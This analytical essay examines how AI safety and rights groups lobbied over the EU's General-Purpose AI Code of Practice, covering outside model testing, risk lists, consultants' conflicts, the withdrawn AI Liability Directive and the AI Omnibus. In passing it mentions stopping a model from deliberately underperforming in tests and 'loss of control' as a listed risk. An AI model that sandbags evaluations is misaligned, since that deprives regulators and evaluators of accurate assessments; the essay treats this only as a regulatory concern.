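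Civil society got a single workshop, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a rights group that took part, said participants were told only minor changes were still possible. Her account of the timing matches the European Commission's notice on the third draft, which lists workshops for civil society and downstream companies among the next steps.

Corporate Europe Observatory is a campaign group, and several of its sources were anonymous. The Commission didn't respond to the group's questions before publication. But the Commission itself advertised the provider workshops, so it isn't in dispute that they took place. The workshops also had some basis in the law. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the Act gives providers the leading role in drawing up a code and everyone else a supporting role.

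Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain similarly told the investigators that the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise", because the AI Office had included civil society, which the Act did not require, and had given the companies direct access. His description is much milder than the investigation's title. A source at another AI governance non-profit was more critical, saying that civil society organisations "felt drowned out" because large technology companies had more policy staff than all of them combined.

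The lobby papers are stronger evidence than the interviews because they show what the companies wanted and when. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become a risk that companies could choose whether to consider, and the third draft included that change. Others may have asked for the same thing. The change was a defeat for rights groups more than for safety groups, whose main subjects stayed on the compulsory list.

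Safety groups' technical knowledge gave them another advantage over most of civil society. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some organisations praised the process as inclusive but found its speed and the technical knowledge it required to be barriers. The speed was a problem for safety groups too, but they would already have had opinions on topics that a writers' association would have struggled with, such as how to stop a model from deliberately underperforming in a test.

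### The consultants

The AI Office hired three organisations to help run the process: Wavestone, a French consultancy; Intellera, an Italian one; and CEPS, the Brussels think tank. Corporate Europe Observatory alleges that all three had conflicts of interest:

- Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, Copilot. Wavestone received a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while it was working for the AI Office.
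- Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, bought Intellera in April 2024.
- CEPS counted Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. Members pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year and can suggest research priorities.

Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that by June 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory was preparing a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions.

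It is less clear whether this breaks the rules. The Commission must reject a contractor whose interests could affect its impartiality. But Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, although he thought they could be a political problem. He wanted to know whether the consultants had declared the ties and whether the Commission had checked.

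Much of the consultants' work was administrative, such as preparing meetings and communicating with participants. The sensitive part was reviewing or summarising written comments. Thirteen drafters could hardly read hundreds of long submissions closely in the time they had, so a summary that shortened a detailed proposal on outside testing to "some respondents want more audits" could have seriously weakened its influence. Nobody has shown that this happened, and checking would require comparing the summaries with the original comments.

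FLI also had a place in the AI forum run by CEPS and Brookings, so the connections were not only with companies. Neither that place nor Google's membership fee proves much about the summaries by itself.

### Was industry outnumbered?

In a private meeting in January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Caroli estimated that industry made up about 20% of the participants, which is consistent with Google's complaint.

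It is hard to check the 20%, because the published totals count different things.

| Number | What it counts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost 1,000 | Organisations and individuals that applied to take part | European Commission |
| 427 | Respondents to the separate public consultation | CEPIC |
| Nearly 400 | Organisations approved to take part | Corporate Europe Observatory |
| A little over 30 | Companies invited to the provider workshops | Corporate Europe Observatory |

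The first figure comes from the European Commission's *AI Office received strong interest for participation* (2024), and the second from CEPIC, which represents picture agencies and joined the process as a rightsholder. The last is inferred from the investigation, which reported that 15 of the invited companies, nearly half, were American.

Caroli doesn't say whether she counted people or organisations, and industry's share could differ greatly between the two. If she counted people, about 200 of the 1,000 participants, or a fifth, came from industry. If nearly all of them represented different companies or trade associations, they would account for around half of the 400 organisations, because many of the other participants were academics and experts who came as individuals. Civil society's share of the organisations could be as low as a tenth if rightsholders and universities were counted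 separately.

The organisations she counts as "industry" also had differing interests, since they include small firms that build on other companies' models and might welcome strict duties for the models' developers. Model developers alone were probably less than a tenth of the organisations, so Google was right about the numbers. But nobody voted on the text, and the 30 or so developers had regular workshops with its drafters that the other 350 organisations could not attend.

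### Who saw the last draft

Written comments on the third draft closed on 30 March 2025. The final Code was due by 2 May but did not appear until 10 July. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) attributes the delay partly to criticism from American technology companies and the Trump administration. The US mission to the EU had sent the Commission a letter objecting to the Code (Euronews, 2025).

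During those months the companies' access improved and everyone else's got worse. On 24 June, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers see revised EU code of practice* that providers had received a shorter draft, which kept outside evaluators but set conditions under which a company could use its own staff. The article was published by MLex, a subscription news service. A small think tank may have had to rely on the trade press to learn what had happened to its main request.

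Six days later, Paul Nemitz, who had just retired from a senior Commission post, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society publicly accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text (*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025). A company with the draft could ask to change a word in a particular exception, while FLI, without it, could do little more than repeat its general request for independent testing, as it did in its German lobby register entry of the same day.

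### The threat not to sign

The companies could also refuse to sign. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign, and Google cast doubt on whether it would. A civil society representative told the investigators that without the companies' signatures the Code was "going to be a joke". The Commission was by then trying to look friendly to business. EPRS (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes an April 2025 action plan for AI that included cutting red tape, and says the Code faced a "challenging political situation" as a result. Many signatures would help show that the EU could regulate AI without driving companies away.

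A think tank has nothing comparable to withhold. The Code did not need its signature.

Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission was underestimating its position. A company that refuses to sign must still find another way to comply, which takes more effort than following the Code. They added that the Commission could adopt the Code without any signatures, perhaps in a stricter version, and so make it the official yardstick for compliance.

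The first half of this argument is convincing, because refusing to sign has drawbacks for a company and the Commission therefore did not have to accept every demand to get signatures. The rest is weaker. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that the Commission would "have to" propose alternative rules if the companies did not sign or if it did not give the Code general validity, whereas Caroli describes this as a possibility. Nemitz and Oueslati also predicted that American judges would order non-signatories to pay heavy damages for negligence, which is a guess about how courts would treat a voluntary foreign document.

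The Commission could have adopted the Code by a formal act in June 2025. That would have meant a public fight with the largest AI companies and the American government over a text that the Commission had presented as a tool to help industry. The AI Omnibus has since removed that option, so a safety group couldn't use the same argument about the next code and would have to threaten companies with common rules written by the Commission.

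Most of the leading developers eventually signed the Code. *Regulating AI Agents* counted 24 signatories by March 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Meta still refusing. Accounts differ on what the Commission gave up in return. Benifei said that providers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse not to uphold the Code, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. EU officials denied that industry pressure had weakened the Code, Dawn reported. Both Benifei and the officials had reasons to say what they did.

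### Stay or walk out?

The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the process on 2 April 2025. It complained of "the exorbitant weight of industry" and the lack of guarantees for the right to information, according to Eunews. Other organisations considered leaving but stayed. One of their representatives told Corporate Europe Observatory that taking part let the Commission "rubber stamp" the result, but that the minimum requirements might drop further without them.

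It was reasonable to worry that organisations would lend the Code legitimacy by taking part without having any influence on it. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits the text to 13 independent experts "with input from over 1,000 stakeholders", including AI safety experts and civil society. That total would include an organisation even if the drafters had rejected all its comments.

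However, threatening to leave is only useful if people would notice the organisation's absence. Journalists cover a walkout by Reporters Without Borders, partly because its members are journalists, but few people outside Brussels would have noticed if Pour Demain had stopped attending. Reporters Without Borders also had less to lose by April, because the third draft had left its main concern optional. The text still included outside testing, which the companies were trying to weaken, and several of the drafters came from AI safety. A safety group that left would have lost its chance to give the drafters arguments for keeping the requirement.

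The revised draft that providers saw in June widened the risk categories to include fundamental rights and democratic processes. The walkout may have contributed to this change, but so may the MEPs who had protested to the Commission, or the rights groups that stayed. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human rights organisation WITNESS calls the final Code robust and asks the Commission to work with civil society when updating it.

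People who stayed in the drafting process could still speak publicly about it. Farrell and Uuk spoke on the record to Corporate Europe Observatory for an investigation that attacked the process, and Oueslati published his criticism of the Commission ten days before the Code came out.

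## How much of what they asked for is in the final Code?

The final Code of July 2025 requires companies to let independent outsiders test their most capable models before release, with two exceptions. This was the safety groups' main request. They got less of what they wanted on risk thresholds, and the Code has no schedule for its own review. Rights groups did worse. In March 2025 the drafters made it optional for companies to consider several risks to fundamental rights, and in July they restored only part of what they had removed.

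### What the letters asked for

Supporters of stricter safety rules sent two joint letters about the Code in 2025. The first went to the chairs early in the year. The news site Pulse-Z attributes it to a "Security Coalition" that included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The signatories had four requests:

- compulsory independent checks of models
- more time to examine risky systems before anyone uses them
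- clear thresholds beyond which a model counts as too dangerous to use
- ways to deal with risks that nobody has thought of yet

The second letter went to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen on 25 June, a day after the trade press reported that companies had seen a revised draft. It had more than 40 signatories, according to CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*. They included Russell, the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American non-profit. The signatories asked for mandatory third-party testing and regular reviews of the Code, with a fast route for emergency changes. They also asked for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 in its wider team.

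No published account names an organiser for either letter, so the letters are poor evidence for the influence of any particular think tank. In early 2025 the signatories asked the drafters to tighten a weak rule on testing. By June the drafters had tightened it, and the signatories were trying to stop companies from getting it removed. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation whose president signed the June letter, presents it in *AI Experts urge Von der Leyen to Resist Attacks on GPAI Code* as a defence of the Code against last-minute lobbying.

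### External assessment, draft by draft

The first draft, from November 2024, called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and received 354 replies. Some respondents wanted a stricter rule and others wanted external assessment to be entirely voluntary, according to the chairs' notes in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies said there were too few competent assessors. They also feared the rule would turn into a system in which they needed permission to release a model.

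The chairs responded by limiting the rule. Under the second draft, which the European Commission published on 19 December 2024, a provider needed "qualified external assessors" for a given risk only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if its own staff lacked the necessary expertise or information. If a provider made a "good faith effort" to find assessors but found none, it could do the assessment itself and explain why. A provider that did use assessors could reject their recommendations, as long as it recorded the disagreement.

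The draft let a company argue in a few pages that its new model was no riskier than an older one, and set no clear standard for how convincing that argument had to be.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) set such a standard. It required independent assessors to examine "all systemic risks identified" unless the provider had safely derived the model from an existing one or could show that it was similarly safe. The criteria for "similarly safe" included that the new model score no higher than the old one on tests of dangerous capabilities and that the provider foresee no new way for it to cause harm.

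The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British group that studies AI's effects on society, thought the drafters had considerably weakened the Code since the first draft. But it was pleased that companies would find it harder to exempt themselves.

Companies got concessions too. The rule on external risk assessments would not apply until 2 November 2025, which gave them time to find assessors. They could reject any assessor who refused to protect trade secrets, even if that left them with none. Industry bodies still called the assessments "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

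The final rule is in an appendix to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Companies that sign the Code "will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", except in two cases:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which must have completed the Code's risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out.
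- The company can't appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early, "such as through a public call open for 20 business days".

A company that uses the second exception has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. It can then release the model.

The drafters also narrowed the outsiders' task. Under the third draft, outsiders would have carried out "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", but under the final version they carry out only the evaluations. They can report, for instance, that a model gives useful help with making a pathogen, but the company doesn't have to let them review its conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable.

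The final Code gives evaluators fairly generous working conditions. It says that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, and that evaluators should, where appropriate, be able to examine a model's inner workings and a version with as few safeguards as possible. After release, companies must give further outside evaluators free access and normally can't delay publication of those evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

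The exception for similar models may be the bigger gap. Suppose a company has outsiders test model A. Model B is slightly more capable, but the Code lets the company disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that don't materially raise the risk, so it can assess B with its own staff. B can then serve as the reference for model C, because a reference model doesn't need to have had outside testing itself. After four or five steps, the company could be selling a model noticeably more capable than the last one outsiders tested before release. The company has to justify each comparison in its report, so the AI Office could object.

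The final rule is close to the one Soder and Oueslati proposed while the drafters were finishing the Code. It includes their default and their four-week search (20 business days in the Code). But it has the exception for similar models, and it lacks the accreditation by the AI Office that they wanted. The second and third drafts mentioned assessors recognised by the Office, but in the final version the company applies the qualification criteria itself. Evaluators also lack the veto over release that FLI asked for in 2023.

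### Thresholds, time and review

The signatories of the first letter wanted thresholds at which a model would count as too dangerous to use, and the Code contains a version of this. For each risk on the Code's compulsory list, a company must define "tiers" based on measurable capabilities, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also describe the precautions that each tier requires. If the company judges the risks unacceptable, taking a safety margin into account, it can't go ahead until it has reduced them.

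The weakness is that each company writes its own risk tiers. One might reject a model that can guide a biology student through making a known pathogen, while another might accept it with a filter on its answers. Both could comply if they justified their choice to the AI Office.

The letter probably wasn't the source of the tiers, because the second draft already described "if-then" requirements, under which a particular capability would trigger particular precautions.

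The final Code gives testers some of the time the signatories asked for, but gives the regulator little. A company can send its full safety report to the AI Office as late as the day of release. A company that the Office considers to be acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. Officials may then receive the details three weeks after the public starts using the model.

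To catch unforeseen risks, the Code requires companies to do "open-ended testing" for unexpected behaviour and to look for systemic risks that aren't on the compulsory list. Beyond that, the best protection is probably a text that officials can change quickly.

An appendix to the third draft recommended a review of the Code every two years and a faster procedure for emergencies that threatened large-scale, irreversible harm. The signatories of the June letter wanted similar provisions, but with a firmer commitment. The final safety chapter has no such appendix. Instead, the chairs published a separate statement urging the Commission to present an updating mechanism. The appendix was only a recommendation, so removing it changed little in law, but it left the signatories with a weaker commitment than the one in the third draft.

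| Request | Letter | What the final Code contains | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory external assessment | Both | Outside evaluations before release, with two exceptions | Mostly met |
| More time before release | Early 2025 | Four weeks for most evaluations, but no advance review by the AI Office | Partly met |
| Thresholds for unacceptable danger | Early 2025 | Compulsory tiers, which each company defines | Partly met |
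| Provision for unforeseen risks | Early 2025 | Open-ended testing and a search for other systemic risks | Mostly met |
| Regular reviews and emergency updates | June 2025 | No schedule or emergency procedure | Refused |
| More staff for the AI Office | June 2025 | Nothing, since a code for companies can't create posts | Outside the Code's scope |

### Incident reports and public disclosure

Neither letter concentrated on incident reporting or public disclosure, and the drafts moved in opposite directions on them.

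| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First report of a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Within 2 to 15 days | Within 2 to 15 days |
| How long to keep incident records | 12 months | 36 months | 5 years |
| Publishing safety frameworks and model reports | Required, with redactions | Only where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Summaries, and only where necessary |
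| Staff who report risks | Reporting channels and protection from retaliation | A commitment not to retaliate | Not retaliating is one example of a "healthy risk culture" |

Safety groups that asked for firm deadlines for reporting incidents got them, as did everyone else who asked. This was an easy request to meet, as the chairs noted "broad-based agreement" that incident reporting belonged in the Code. They adapted the deadlines from the AI Act's existing rules for high-risk systems. For example, companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model.

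The disclosure rule became weaker in each version. The chairs said they had changed it in the third draft to fit the AI Act better. CAIDP, which took part in three of the working groups, complained that the third draft moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act" on transparency and fundamental rights. The AI Office still receives the full documents, so mainly people outside it lose access. A think tank that wants to check whether a company's tiers are reasonable may have only a summary.

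The loss of the commitment on retaliation is less serious than it looks, because EU whistleblower law still applies. But the chairs saw gaps in that law and asked the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel.

### Which risks must companies assess?

The list of systemic risks caused the worst dispute between the drafters and civil society. A company has to analyse every risk on the compulsory list and set tiers for it, but it has to analyse other risks only if it concludes that they are systemic.

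The second draft had five compulsory risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; and loss of human oversight. The third draft moved discrimination to a separate list of risks "for potential consideration", as Google and Microsoft had asked. It kept the other four and renamed the last one "loss of control". The separate list also included privacy and child sexual abuse material, which companies had at least committed to considering under the second draft.

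The chairs explained that they wanted the compulsory list to cover only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and that they thought other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules, dealt better with the rest.

The legal argument was about the definition of systemic risk in Article 3 of the AI Act. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and it must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The chairs stressed the first condition. A cheap, simple model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as an advanced one, so on their reading discrimination is not usually a systemic risk. Their critics argued that naming fundamental rights in the definition would achieve very little if risks to those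 rights almost never qualified.

The critics included politicians who had negotiated the Act for Parliament and for Spain's Council presidency. In March 2025 they wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They argued that the Code's drafters had confused the question of which models the strict rules cover with the question of which risks providers must assess. In their view, a model's capabilities help to decide whether the rules apply, but once they do, its provider must assess all the large-scale risks it poses, including those to rights and democracy. As negotiators, they knew what they had intended, but a court would rely mainly on the Act's text.

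Rights groups sent Virkkunen a letter of their own. In *Civil society's urgent warning*, 5Rights Foundation, Avaaz, the Ada Lovelace Institute and others argued that the third draft made it optional for companies to investigate whether their models endangered people's rights, which had previously been mandatory.

The signatories also responded to the chairs' claim that the draft built on safety frameworks many companies already used. They wrote that all but one of those frameworks failed to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material. They rejected the idea that firms building products on a model could deal with these risks alone, because some of the risks come from how the developer trained the model. For example, if a model has learned to rate women's job applications lower, a small recruitment firm that uses it may not be able to find or remove the cause.

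Pour Demain and The Future Society also signed the rights groups' letter. They had their own reasons, because outside assessors would examine only the risks that the company had identified. If a company could leave risks off its list, it could also limit what outsiders tested.

The final Code still has only four compulsory risks, but it restores part of the requirement to investigate others. Companies must list other possible systemic risks under five headings, including fundamental rights. They must draw on examples such as discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and child sexual abuse material, and describe the process in their report to the AI Office.

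However, the chairs kept their own reading of the law when they brought back the procedure. The Code says that an "essential" characteristic of a systemic risk is that it is specific to high-impact capabilities. A company can no longer ignore discrimination, but it can conclude that its new model discriminates no more than older ones do and take no further action.

### Did catastrophic risks crowd out present harms?

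Iwańska and colleagues raised this worry in their 2024 guide for rights groups, and the third draft seemed to bear it out. Assessing loss of control, mostly a future concern, stayed compulsory, while assessing discrimination became optional even though it already harms people. Sarah Andrew of Avaaz told Pulse-Z that if the drafters got the list of risks wrong, the whole system built on it would be flawed.

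Two of the safety groups signed the rights groups' letter. According to CADE, the signatories of the June letter, including Hinton and Russell, also objected to making the assessment of risks to fundamental rights optional.

The charge that safety groups pushed discrimination off the list is weak. The second draft included both discrimination and weapons, so keeping one didn't require removing the other, and the documented requests to remove discrimination came from companies.

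It is harder to dismiss a subtler charge, that the drafters' own focus on advanced models pushed discrimination down the list even if no safety group lobbied against it. The chairs excluded discrimination by asking whether a risk was specific to the most advanced capabilities, which is a natural question for people who study the most advanced models, as several of the drafters did. In their final statement, the chairs urged the Commission to say that the duties apply only to "risks that are specific to the frontier of capabilities".

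The narrow reading has some merit, because a company that must test for a dozen risks might test for all of them badly. This is a reason to limit the list to the most serious risks, but illegal discrimination against millions of people could well be one of them.

### Did the safety groups cause the rule on outside testing?

Researchers who study lobbying usually judge whether it worked by comparing what each side asked for with what it got, tracing how the decision developed, or asking the people involved.

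The safety groups look successful when their requests are compared with the final Code, but how successful depends on which request a researcher picks. They got nearly everything the June letter asked for on testing, but much less than the veto FLI wanted in 2023. Some companies wanted external assessment to be entirely voluntary, and they did not get that. Under this method, a group also gets the same credit whether or not the drafters read its submission.

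The testing rule became weaker in December 2024, and the chairs said this was partly because companies had objected. They said they had not made it voluntary because other participants continued to "strongly emphasise" the importance of mandatory testing before release. This shows that the demand for mandatory testing affected the text. The chairs did not name those participants, who could have been safety groups, academics or both.

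The rule became stricter in March, after the first letter, which is consistent with the letter having worked. But the chairs' notes on the third draft explain the concessions to companies in much more detail than the stricter rule. They mention requests for clearer definitions of "similar" models and "sufficient evidence", which could have come from companies as easily as from safety groups.

The length of the search for an evaluator is better evidence of Soder and Oueslati's influence. It was "at least two weeks" in the third draft and is 20 business days in the final Code, which matches the four weeks they proposed. But the Code gives the same 20 days as a suitable length for an evaluation, so the drafters may have been using a standard period. The Code also presents a search of that length only as an example of a sufficient one. If Soder and Oueslati did cause the change, they improved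 a detail of a rule that was already in the draft.

The third method is to ask insiders. The chairs wrote that they had incorporated feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, but this is weak evidence because any chair would say it. They were more specific about staffing, endorsing "the view recently put forward by a group of AI experts" that the AI Office needed 100 people in its safety unit and 200 in total. The letter to von der Leyen two weeks earlier gave the same figures, so the chairs had almost certainly read it, but they had no power to hire anyone.

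The June letter's signatories also took an estimate from the drafters. They wrote that most of the Code's duties would apply to between five and fifteen companies, a range the drafters had been using since at least March.

Interviews could add more, but only if the questions were precise. A chair asked whether civil society was helpful will politely say yes. It would be more useful to ask who first suggested the 20 days, or whether the chairs ever considered dropping outside testing and, if so, why they didn't. Even then, people often forget where they got an idea, and a chair accused of giving in to companies has a reason to emphasise what she took from everyone else.

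### What else could explain it?

The chairs may have wanted outside testing themselves. Outside testing was in the first draft, before anyone had commented on a text, although the Commission had already held its public consultation. The chairs' final statement shows that they had strong opinions of their own, since it called for the AI Office to have more staff and to set up a unit to follow developments in the most advanced AI.

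Some of their opinions did not match the safety groups' interests. They also wanted the Commission to apply the strictest duties only to the most advanced models, for example by updating the computing threshold, which many companies would welcome.

Another explanation is that the Code mostly records what companies were already doing. The Ada Lovelace Institute criticized the third draft for drawing largely on existing company practices and voluntary international agreements. The rights groups' letter cites safety frameworks from nine companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such frameworks explain the Code's risk tiers better than a letter from early 2025 does.

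International agreements probably had a similar effect on the list of risks. Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account. In the second draft, the chairs said that one consideration in choosing the risks was whether major international documents, such as the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, recognized them. Biological weapons and cyberattacks would very likely have been listed even if no safety group had taken part.

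But existing practice does not explain the whole Code. The chairs described publishing safety frameworks and model reports as "a common practice in the industry" but still weakened that requirement. Companies may be happy to do something voluntarily and still resist a rule that stops them from changing their minds. They had the same reason to resist compulsory outside testing, and some of them did. That rule survived, so the chairs, the people who kept writing to them, or both must have supported it with determination.

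## What did they do when the EU moved to loosen its AI rules?

In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, which FLI had asked it to revive. Nine months later it proposed the AI Omnibus, which postponed some of the AI Act's rules and trimmed others. Rights groups publicly opposed both decisions, while safety groups left much less of a public record, although the rules they cared about most, those for general-purpose models, survived almost unchanged.

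### The AI Liability Directive

The directive would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. Suppose hospital software wrongly sends a patient home and her condition gets worse. To win damages, she would normally have to prove that somebody was at fault and that the fault caused her injury, but the evidence is probably in the developer's files. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the Commission's 2022 proposal would have let courts demand evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault caused the injury. The company could still have tried to disprove this.

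Liability matters to safety groups because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, even if no official has told it which tests to run. This works less well for the worst accidents, since no company could pay for them. The Future of Life Institute (2023) published a position paper on the directive before calling for its revival.

For a few weeks, a revival of the AI Liability Directive seemed possible. On 21 January 2025 Axel Voss, the MEP in charge of it, set out a timetable for its adoption, according to Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025). On 11 February the Commission listed it for withdrawal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" between governments. US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised the EU's approach to AI at the Paris summit. His criticism may have influenced the Commission, but the directive's prospects were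 already poor, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025).

Accounts of Poland's position don't quite match. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* reports that Poland, which then held the Council presidency, had expressed interest in continuing work on the directive. But ECA Maastricht's *EU drops AI Liability Directive* lists Poland and France among the governments that backed its withdrawal. Poland may have changed its mind.

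Parliament was split as well. Voss and Brando Benifei asked the Commission to include an updated directive in its next package of digital laws (Agence Europe, *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*). But in May, the internal market committee voted 32 to 15 to reject the text, which it considered premature (Agence Europe, *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*).

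Most of the organised defence of the directive came from consumer and rights groups. The co-signatories of the consumer organisation BEUC's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025) were ARTICLE 19, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, CDT Europe, Enforce and Mozilla. The signatories accepted that the proposal "could be improved" and asked the Commission to start work on new liability rules immediately. FLI did not sign, and it does not appear to have campaigned publicly for the directive after the Commission's announcement. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025.

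People harmed by AI can still use the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. Its main difference from the abandoned directive, according to Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2026) in *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them*, is that a court can order a company to disclose evidence only once a case has begun. The abandoned directive would have helped people who were still deciding whether to sue. The patient in the example must now risk the cost of a lawsuit to find out whether she has a good case.

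### How the Omnibus became law

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025 because, it said, national governments had been slow to appoint authorities and the standards for high-risk AI systems were not ready. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that the Commission expected savings of up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of that would come from dropping companies' duty to make sure their staff understood AI. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature".

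The rules for high-risk systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Caroli pointed out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that the Commission could have postponed them through a separate short law, which might have passed in a couple of months. Instead, the Commission put the delay in the Omnibus, so Parliament and the Council had to negotiate everything else in it against the same deadline. If they missed it, companies would have had to follow the original rules for a few months and then possibly stop.

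The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026. Parliament adopted its own by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. The two institutions reached a deal on 7 May, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June.

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Final law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring | Delay until standards are ready, or December 2027 at the latest | Fixed start on 2 December 2027 |
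| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | Delay until standards are ready, or August 2028 at the latest | Fixed start on 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Stays under the Act's high-risk rules | Moves to the EU's separate machinery rules |
| Public register of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | Abolish the duty to register | Keep the duty, but require less information |
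| New bans | None | AI that generates intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| Duties for general-purpose models | No delay | No delay |

The machinery change was the most contested. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi and eight other organisations blame it on pressure from industry and the German government. They fear that machinery law will cover the risk of a robot arm hitting someone but not software that monitors workers or sets their pace unfairly. Parliament had wanted lighter rules for a wider range of products than the final change covered.

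The delay also gives companies a reason to release products early. EDRi warns that systems on the market before December 2027 may avoid the full duties unless the provider substantially changes the system. A company with a nearly finished hiring tool could therefore avoid those duties by launching it in November 2027 instead of January 2028.

The AI Office gained power. It now supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, as well as AI systems built by the same company as their underlying model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The National Law Review compares the Office's new powers with those of competition regulators. The Office can carry out inspections and impose repeated penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover while a breach continues.

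Parliament and the Council both added the bans, which apply from December 2026. EDRi agreed that the harms were severe but objected that negotiators had rushed the wording. It also said the bans should not make a deregulatory package look like a protective one.

### Was the delay justified?

The best argument for the delay is that many companies could not have complied properly in August 2026. Hanane Taidi, who heads an association of the firms that check products against the Act, explained one reason in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). Many governments had missed the deadline for appointing the authorities that approve these firms, so a manufacturer that needed an outside certificate might have had nowhere to get one. Her members earn money from such checks, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

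Some critics thought the Omnibus did too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", giving companies more time to prepare for the same excessive rules. *AI omnibus* (2026), a paper from the technology industry's trade association, DIGITALEUROPE, likewise treats the delay as a pause that should allow time for deeper simplification.

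EDRi argues that the Commission and governments should have supplied the missing guidance, staff and compliance tools instead of changing the law. EDRi fairly blames them for the problem, but its argument would not have helped a company that had to comply in August with a standard that did not yet exist.

EDRi has a much better case against the rest of the package. Missing standards are a reason to postpone a rule that depends on them, but a provider already knows the countries where its system is on sale, so missing standards don't justify removing that list from a public register. According to Niestadt, small companies that replied to the Commission's consultation mostly asked for guidance, support tools and simpler compliance, not changes to the law.

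The broader argument was that regulation holds back European AI. A German Marshall Fund report, summarised in FLI's newsletter, countered that the Act can hardly explain why Europe is behind when many of its provisions have not taken effect. The Centre for Future Generations had argued in its RAISE submission that trust speeds up adoption. Neither reply addresses the problem of companies that could not get a certificate in time.

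### Where the safety groups stood

Rights groups opposed the changes throughout. Before the Commission published its proposal, they asked it to halt any attempt to reopen the AI Act. In February 2026 they asked for the registration duty back. As the final negotiations approached, 40 organisations, including Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, used Amnesty International's *Open Letter* to call on all three EU institutions to reject the Omnibus. In June, EDRi and its partners asked MEPs to vote down the finished deal.

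Outright rejection was unlikely, because Parliament had just backed its negotiating position by such a wide margin that about 260 MEPs would have had to switch sides to defeat it. In the letter, the organisations still put their objections on record and also made narrower requests that the negotiators could grant, such as restoring the full register entry.

None of the main safety groups signed the letter. FLI, The Future Society, Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations do not appear to have published their own position papers on the Omnibus either. This doesn't show that they were neutral about the delay, because a group may oppose a proposal in private meetings, or may agree with a letter's criticisms but not with its demand to reject the whole law.

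FLI's published work leans towards general-purpose models. Its newsletter reported Parliament's vote without taking a side. The same issue presented an overview by Eliška Andrš, a policy researcher at FLI, of how the Commission could enforce the duties for general-purpose models from August 2026. By June 2026 FLI had dropped the Act from its declared lobbying aims in Germany, which had pressed for the machinery change. This suggests that FLI put its effort into the rules for models, but it is weak evidence of what FLI thought of the delay.

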